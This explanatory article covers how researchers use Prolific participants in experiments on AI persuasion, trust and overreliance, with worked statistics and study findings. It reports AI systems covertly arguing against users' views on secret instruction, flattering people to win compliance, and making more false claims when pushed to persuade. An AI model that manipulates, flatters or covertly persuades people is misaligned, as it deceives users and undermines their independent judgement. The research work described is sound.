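# Prolific as a source of participants for experiments on AI persuasion and human–AI interaction

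## How an experiment with Prolific participants works

Prolific is an online platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. A researcher posts a study, such as a questionnaire or a conversation with a chatbot, and members complete it for a fixed reward. AI researchers use Prolific to measure how people respond to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text how to write and converse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited participants there for its large persuasion experiments.

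Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley launched Prolific in April 2014, when both were doctoral students, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Oxford startup Prolific takes on Amazon*. Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023) reported that Bradley researched genomic sequencing, but the social scientists around him were struggling to find enough respondents and to reach the same people again with follow-up questions. The company had a pool of about 120,000 people at the time of that article. Osbourne (2026) reported in *What's New*, the company's monthly bulletin, that by June 2026 more than 350,000 people had been active in the previous 90 days, including over 134,000 in the United States and over 58,000 in the United Kingdom.

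Prolific runs an online panel of people who have signed up to take paid studies. It keeps a waiting list, invites about 13% of applicants from it, and admits roughly 55% of those invited, so about 7% of applicants get in. Each must show a government identity document and record a live video selfie, which Prolific asks them to repeat at random intervals. Prolific also verifies age and country of residence. Most other information about participants, such as their politics or religion, is self-reported.

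Prolific appeals to AI researchers mainly because it lets them recruit many participants at an affordable price. Kobi Hackenburg, then at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wanted to plot how the persuasiveness of political messages grows with the size of the model that writes them, which required many readers for each model. Prolific's *How politically persuasive can AI be?* (2024), a promotional case study, attributes his choice of the platform to scale, cost and the ability to select participants in advance. A 20-minute study at $12 an hour pays each person $4. With the one-third fee for academic customers listed in Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, a thousand participants cost about $5,330 before any tax.

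### Choosing who can take part

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment that illustrates the whole procedure. The researchers tested whether a short lesson on how developers train LLMs makes people harder for an AI to persuade. They opened the study to English-speaking US residents who had completed at least 10 earlier submissions on Prolific and had an approval rate of at least 85%. The approval rate is the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted. Prolific reports that researchers rejected only 0.5% of all submissions in 2025, so the 85% minimum probably excluded few people. The requirement of 10 submissions excluded every newcomer. Researchers who want inexperienced participants can instead set a maximum number of earlier submissions, as Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* explains.

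Filters restrict who can take part, but they don't control the mix of people who do. A researcher who wants the mix to resemble a country's population can choose what Prolific calls a representative sample, which it offers for the United States and the United Kingdom. The standard version sets quotas for combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 subgroups, and Prolific gives each subgroup one place before dividing the rest in proportion to census figures. Other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region. The minimum sample is 300. Places in each subgroup go mainly to whoever comes first, and most representative samples fill in two to four days. If places remain empty after 48 hours, the researcher can remove the age limits on them.

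The quotas do not cover education, socio-economic status or familiarity with AI. The top age bracket is 55 and over, so a sample could meet that quota with only people in their late fifties. Familiarity with AI matters in this field. In Fan and colleagues' study, which used filters rather than quotas, about 74% of participants used generative AI more than once a week. A representative sample in Prolific's sense is also still an opt-in sample of people who chose to join a panel. Prolific itself warns that people who do not use research platforms are missing altogether, whereas a random draw from the population would also reach them.

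### From the posted study to payment

Once a researcher publishes a study, eligible members see it on their dashboards with its reward. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, an algorithm gives some members priority, based partly on how often they take part, so that the most active members do not take every place. The reward must come to at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends £9 or $12. Everyone who completes the study receives the same sum, however long they take. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the company calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants took, to catch researchers who underestimate the length of their studies. Fan and colleagues paid $12 an hour and had 313 usable participants within two days.

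After participants consented, the researchers told them that the scenarios were simulated and that they would not spend real money, but asked them to act as if the tasks were real. Among people who agreed to donate to a charity, the average gift was $62.54 in one group and $71.81 in the other, or five to six hours' pay at the study's own rate. The simulation affected these amounts, so they are better read as what people said they would give than as actual spending.

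Participants then took an attention check, which tests whether they are reading carefully. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* permits two types: nonsensical questions, and instructional manipulation checks, which place an instruction where only a careful reader will find it. Fan and colleagues used the second type. Two ordinary-looking questions asked whether the participant liked large cities, but the paragraph above them said to answer "three" to the first, add three, and give the result as the second answer.

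Participants answered some background questions, and the researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The other worked through LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which the user plays an LLM in training, predicting the next word and choosing between answers. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to extract money for no stated cause, and the third helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain "featured" hotels. With the first two, people exchanged six to ten turns with the chatbot before deciding whether to pay. The researchers measured whether each person agreed to pay or, in the hotel scenario, picked a promoted hotel.

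When a participant submits the study, the researcher approves or rejects the submission. Approval triggers payment. Rejection requires grounds that Prolific allows, such as a failed attention check that meets its conditions. Prolific automatically approves submissions that nobody reviews within 21 days. By default, participants who quit partway are not paid, and their place reopens for someone else.

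Researchers can also question the same people again weeks later, which is how persuasion experiments test whether a change of mind lasted. Each participant has a Prolific ID, so researchers don't need names to do this. They pay participants separately for each wave of questions, and only those who completed the earlier waves can enter the next. Prolific's *What's New* bulletin for May 2026 reported that some researchers had kept 90% of their participants over 30 days, and others 66% over 60 daily waves. Prolific chose these figures as showcases, so an ordinary study may well lose more participants.

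### What the comparison measures

Such experiments estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between people randomly assigned to an intervention and people randomly assigned to a control group that does not receive it. Suppose 1,000 people enter a study. Half talk to an LLM that argues for a policy, and the other half talk to the LLM about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. If the persuasion group averages 58 and the control group 50, the treatment effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp).

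The control group's 50 is an estimate of how the persuasion group would have answered, on average, without the argument. The estimate is justified because participants are assigned at random, so before the conversation the two groups differ only by chance, whether in politics, patience or traits that nobody thought to measure. These chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference with 500 people in each group is 30 × √(2/500), or about 1.9 pp, and the 95% confidence interval around the 8 pp runs from roughly 4 to 12. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 20, which includes zero, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The 8 pp is an average, and it could come from everyone moving 8 points or from one person in five moving 40 and the rest not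 moving.

Every participant in the study by Fan and colleagues faced a persuasive chatbot, so the treatment was the tutorial, and the question was whether it reduced persuasion. Because the outcome was yes or no, they compared odds, the chance of being persuaded divided by the chance of not being persuaded. The odds in the tutorial group were 0.58 times those in the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 0.96, or from 26% to 49% on the same assumption, so the tutorial may have had a large effect or almost none.

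### When participants drop out

This reasoning assumes that the researchers analyse the groups formed by random assignment. Attrition, the loss of participants after they are assigned to a condition but before the outcome is measured, can break that assumption. Fan and colleagues analysed 274 (58%) of the 469 people who began the study.

| Reason for the loss | People lost | People left | Timing |
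|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish, or failed the first attention check | 156 | 313 | Partly before random assignment, possibly partly after |
| Failed the second attention check | 37 | 276 | After assignment and conversation |
| Exceeded the permitted rounds of conversation | 2 | 274 | After assignment, during conversation |

Losing participants before random assignment narrows the population under study. Someone who skims the instructions and fails the first check is never assigned to a group, so the comparison between tutorial and video stays fair, but it describes only people who read instructions carefully. The experiment cannot show whether careless readers would respond to the tutorial in the same way.

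Losses after assignment can be more harmful, because the treatment itself may influence who leaves. In the invented example, suppose each group has 100 people and the LLM persuades nobody, so both groups would average 50. Twenty people in the persuasion group, who would have averaged 30, dislike the policy, find the chatbot irritating and close the window. The remaining 80 average (100 × 50 − 20 × 30) / 80 = 55, so the researchers report a 5 pp effect when the true effect is zero. If people who strongly supported the policy had left instead, the estimate would have been too low. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

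The 37 people who failed the second check belong to this more worrying group. That check came after the conversation and asked about its content. In the donation scenario, for instance, participants had to identify the charity's name. Removing people who failed could skew the comparison, because a person's attention at that point may depend on whether they have just played a game or watched an 11-minute video. The 156 are harder to judge because the figure combines people who failed the opening check, before assignment, with people who did not finish, some of whom may have quit during the tutorial or the video.

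The final numbers are somewhat reassuring, because the groups ended at similar sizes (141 with the tutorial and 133 with the video) and did not differ significantly on seven background measures, including trust in AI and education. But such checks cover only the traits that researchers measured, and some comparisons within the study rest on very few people. Of the 34 participants who watched the video and then talked to the chatbot that asked for money without stating a cause, 11 (32.4%) agreed to pay. If the exclusions removed five other people from this group, the figure with them included could be anywhere from 28% to 41%, depending on how many of the five would have agreed.

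Prolific's rules make attrition easy to overlook. When someone quits, their place reopens for someone else, so a study that asked for 300 completed submissions can end with 300 whether 310 people started it or 450. Readers therefore need to know how many people entered each group and how many left it, and in a study with follow-up waves they need both numbers for every wave.

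## What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments on AI persuasion lost few people after random assignment, so attrition is less of a problem for them than for the study by Fan and colleagues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults recruited through Prolific. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked by text to one of 19 LLMs, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for 707 positions. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side, compared with a control group.

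Only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants dropped out between being assigned to a condition and giving their final rating. Dropout rates differed somewhat between conditions, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held. The paper's count of 76,977 participants is the sum over three experiments. Many people took part more than once, since Prolific's account IDs show 42,357 different people.

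### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg first used Prolific to study how model size affects persuasion. Size mattered in the new experiments, but post-training (the further training a model receives after it has learned from text) could matter more.

| Change | Added persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
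| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to supply facts, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.50 pp difference in persuasiveness between them probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.19 pp. In their own post-training, they used past conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose among them. This made an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, a small model by current standards, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training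 raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%.

The successful methods all led models to make more factual claims. Across the eight persuasion strategies that the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than plain instructions to provide evidence. However, the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to supply facts may also change a conversation in other ways. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

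When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one large model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told it to fabricate information. In the 500 conversations that they predicted would be the most persuasive, the models moved people 15.9 pp, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

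Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The models received people's initial ratings and their reasons for them, and in later experiments also their age, politics and other details, but no method of using this information added more than 1 percentage point. The average gain was about 5% of the 8.5 percentage points that models achieved without it.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed US participants from Prolific six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were personalised to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. Participants divided a bonus of 10 cents between themselves and the charities. In the first of two experiments, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second,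 personalised posts raised 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a gain of almost a quarter, or about 0.26 cents.

Differences between the designs could explain this. A chatbot gets information about people from what they write, so a profile may add less to its replies than to a 280-character post, which cannot respond to its reader. Participants in the donation study also saw all the posts side by side, so a personalised post could take money from the others without increasing the total. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts both times, so the new result may come from the new human writers, who addressed people like themselves, or from chance.

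The conversational format cannot be the whole explanation, because Caffier and colleagues also list a study of conversations with GPT-4 (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) among those where personal information helped. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample than earlier work, so their small estimate is the more precise one for political conversations.

### AI against expert persuaders

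An effect of 9 or 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. The 6,923 persuadees came from Prolific and were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed UK policies.

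| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament on Prolific | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
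| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After using it, the debaters made more factual claims, but their improvement of 1 percentage point was not statistically significant.

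The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its speed and message length. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to wait about 92 seconds and write roughly 55 words per message, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write, which helps in text conversations. The experiment cannot show who would be more persuasive in speech, where an AI could not deliver 300 words at once, or if the human persuader were a friend.

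A fourth experiment measured donations. Each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus (about 21p), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more (about 7p). The canvassers worked by text, and professional fundraisers may do better in person.

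### Why changed opinions need not lead to action

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults from Prolific to talk to an AI about a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

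The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on so few points. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively.

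In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. People who already agree with a petition have little room to agree more but may sign it when a chatbot asks, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss that effect.

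### How long the effects last

In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up on the comparison with experts by asking persuadees from the three policy experiments to rate the policies again, and 2,782 did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, persuadees received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much persuadees gave. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

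Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to inattention or to people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a fair defence of the remaining 1.9 pp, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 pp was a real change of mind that faded and how much was politeness.

### Would people listen without being paid?

Participants in these studies spend several minutes on a political subject chosen for them, which people can seldom be relied on to do elsewhere. The *Science* paper itself says it is unclear how far people will hold demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey, and the petition study also warns of "captive attention". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the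 AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world.

Payment does not fully explain participants' attention. In the *Science* experiments, people earned their fixed fee after two turns of conversation but continued for seven on average. Their willingness to continue is weak evidence of whether they would have started without pay.

The other replies concern whether the effects are real and widespread. Participants gave up real money, though it was a bonus they had just received. In the comparison with experts, the researchers split persuadees into 49 groups based on 14 characteristics, such as politics, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the experts in 45 of them. However, all 49 groups consist of people who chose to take paid studies.

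Repeated participation is a related worry, because people may learn what such studies are about. Persuadees in the three policy experiments had about four conversations each on average. The AI's lead also appeared in their first sessions, which suggests that practice within the study did not create it. But some persuadees may have argued with a persuasive AI before the study. The earlier *Science* experiments had 42,357 participants, almost three-quarters of the number of UK members Prolific counted as active in mid-2026 (58,000), so some people probably took part in both sets of experiments.

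None of this shows how often such conversations would happen if people could choose their own subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to measuring that. They used Prolific only for a pilot. For the main experiment, they emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 of them used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some then had one openly persuasive conversation of the usual kind.

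Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would have shifted support in a ballot on the policy by 1 and 21 percentage points. AI persuasion is therefore not limited to Prolific's members. It may be stronger among them, since the pilot produced effects of 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations with two models. But the voters had already spent twelve weeks with a chatbot and answered many questions about the policy, so the difference may not be due to who took part.

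The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so. But even among users who received at least one argument about it because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. Because the covert chatbot made passing remarks rather than a sustained argument, the result does not show what would happen if people chose to have a long political conversation.

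Even these users were paid $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, although they could talk about whatever they liked. Without payment, people bring up politics only occasionally. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of 250,000 US conversations from late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. These figures don't measure whether people would stay if the chatbot started arguing with them.

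Campaigns can also pay for attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by LLM costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI is moderately cheaper, but the cost of getting attention makes its advantage far smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

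Whether AI persuasion is already changing opinions outside experiments is a separate question. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology, so we should expect to see results if it worked in practice, but this assumes the results would be visible. Velez and colleagues had random assignment and 2,566 people who answered the final survey, yet their estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Nobody could detect an effect of that size from election results alone. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the lab, but stresses how hard it is to know.

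The field experiment provides evidence of a small effect, for one deliberately restrained method and one policy. The estimated shift was 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes both no effect and a shift large enough to decide a close vote.

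## What the experiments on trust and reliance found

Most of the persuasion experiments concerned political questions with no agreed answer, so they cannot show whether people were wise to change their minds. Experiments on reliance mostly use questions that have a correct answer, so researchers can test whether people follow an AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance.

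### Separating good reliance from bad

In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used it for predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, though they recruited through a platform called Lancers rather than Prolific. Two rates describe how well people use the advice:

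- The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right.
- The retention rate is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong.

Someone who always copies the AI has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of zero, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

Suppose Anna and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 70 of them. Before seeing the advice, each person is right on 40 of the 70 decisions that the AI gets right and 20 of the 30 that it gets wrong, for a total of 60. Neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

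| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 27 of 30 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Retention rate | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 93 | 78 |
| Final answers that are right | 71 | 80 |

With the AI's advice, Anna's score rises from 60 to 71, but she also changes 16 right answers to wrong ones. She agrees with the AI 93% of the time, and would have scored 70 by copying it throughout. Ben agrees with it less and does better. Anna's agreement rate also overstates the AI's influence, because she and the AI already agreed on 50 decisions before she saw any advice.

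### Recruiting people who know the task

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used Prolific's filters to find people with relevant experience. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria, spoke fluent German and said they had bought or evaluated used cars. The researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Participants saw the advice before giving any answer, so the researchers measured how often they followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice.

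Participants overrode about 28% of the AI's correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. They made the right decision 62% to 67% of the time, depending on how much the researchers showed them, but would have been right 75% of the time by always following the AI's advice.

Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The fuller display made participants more likely to follow correct advice (77.4% versus 67.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). Accuracy rose mainly because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

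Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, participants overrode wrong advice 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were not shown, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they disagreed.

### Learning whether an assistant is reliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people rely on AI more sensibly once they know how often it is wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it, and answered those five again.

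Over the first four conversations, the LLM established a track record of being always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how many adopted its answer. Some participants were shown the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | People advised by the LLM | Last question | Feedback | Adopted its answer after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
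|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | One they had right and were sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | One they had right and were sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 Prolific members | One they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

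People learned to distrust a bad assistant only if they received feedback. In Experiment 3, the LLM always argued for a wrong answer at the end, even if it had been right until then, so the results can be converted directly into the share of right answers that participants kept. After four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong, participants kept 79% of their right answers if they had received feedback and 52% if they had not.

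The gap between 48% and 38% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive. With only 97 people, a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

Participants detected some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback adopted 81% of the true answers that the LLM urged on them and 48% of the false ones. But the people who had resisted false answers did not become warier of the assistant. Even in Experiment 1, where participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, 61% of them adopted its last answer.

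Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology students at one US university, with an average age of about 21. To compare the LLM with human advisers in Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues needed many people online at once to form pairs, so they recruited 386 US adults on Prolific. These participants had an average age of 37 and received $11 for about 40 minutes. Of these, 123 played the adviser and 263 made the decisions.

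Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's answer 65% of the time, in line with AI's lead in the persuasion experiments. Like Anna's 93%, these rates include many cases where the participant and adviser agreed from the start or the adviser was right. In first conversations where they disagreed, the LLM persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%. In the last conversation, after the adviser had been right half the time, the figures were 55% and 45%.

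The comparison between human and AI advisers is sound for these Prolific members because the researchers assigned most of them at random. They moved 66 people to the LLM when no partner arrived within three minutes, but the LLM still had the lead when those people were excluded.

These experiments can't establish whether Prolific members rely on AI more than students do, because the researchers also replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, dropped six questions and changed how they chose the last one. The most worrying result, that decision-makers failed to learn without feedback, comes only from students, since every decision-maker in Experiment 4 received feedback. In both groups, a better record made an LLM more persuasive when decision-makers received feedback.

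### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In the experiments above, participants had to choose an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 Prolific members, who could decline to answer. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models often answered five of the six correctly, so these five experiments show what people do with wrong advice, not how often they would receive it.

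Base pay was £0.30. In three of the experiments, half of the participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | How the advice appeared | Declined, no stakes: without AI / with AI | Declined, with stakes: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% / 6% | not tested |
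| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | 44% / 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | 843 | As in 2, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

Without stakes, people with access to AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI therefore led many of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

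In Experiment 3, stakes helped a little, reducing requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raising right answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the averages, participants without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and those with AI lost about 36 cents.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In Experiment 2, where participants also had to rate their confidence, far fewer declined to answer, even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged guessing. People in a paid study may also feel obliged to answer, and may assume that a tool built into the questionnaire is meant to be used. But the drop with AI appeared in all five experiments, and chance cannot plausibly explain it.

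### Advice on personal matters

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults on Prolific for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem from their own lives, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

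By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. The high figure in the control group is a reason for caution, since some people may say yes to please the researchers or because the suggestion was easy. Giving the model personal details raised the rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

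Personal problems seldom have one correct answer, so the researchers could not calculate correction or retention rates. They instead measured well-being by combining several questionnaires on mood and health. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, but the groups did not differ at the follow-up. A filter had removed potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the model's output, so the study cannot show whether participants would have rejected dangerous advice.

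Flattery may make people more willing to follow advice, though the evidence from these two studies is correlational. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, but detected no such association with a broader measure of sycophancy. Jones and colleagues found that an LLM was more likely to persuade people if it flattered them in its first message.

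*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice weakened people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others. The paper does not say where those participants came from.

### Stakes, familiarity and brief contact

Participants in most of these experiments lost little or nothing when they made mistakes. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues paid extra for accuracy. Even 10 cents a question made people consult the AI less, so part of the overreliance probably reflects a lack of effort. People may be more careful when their own savings or health are at stake.

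The evidence on personal advice is less encouraging. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, and 62% of people with the most severe problems said they had followed it. However, they did not assign stakes at random, and most conversations were about fairly minor issues.

People may also be more willing to take an AI's advice than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 Prolific members in the US and UK to choose among three AI advisers for hypothetical tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only advise them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

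Unfamiliar tasks probably raise reliance. In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people were easier to persuade when they were less sure of their answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that the LLM had almost no advantage in arguing for the truth when people were 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident. People often consult AI about things they don't know, so the unsure participants may be more realistic.

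The evidence is mixed on whether people who know a subject are less easily swayed by AI. Mishra and colleagues found that participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often, whereas Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder for an LLM to persuade. Familiarity with AI may increase reliance on it. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, experienced chatbot users followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often, which matters on Prolific because many of its members use AI regularly.

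Shifts were much smaller in an experiment that used a more familiar task and offered a bonus for accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person was over 21. A one-line AI recommendation moved their estimates by 7 percentage points on average, compared with a 33-point shift in confidence in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. The short message may explain much of the difference, and so may the many cases where the AI confirmed what people already thought.

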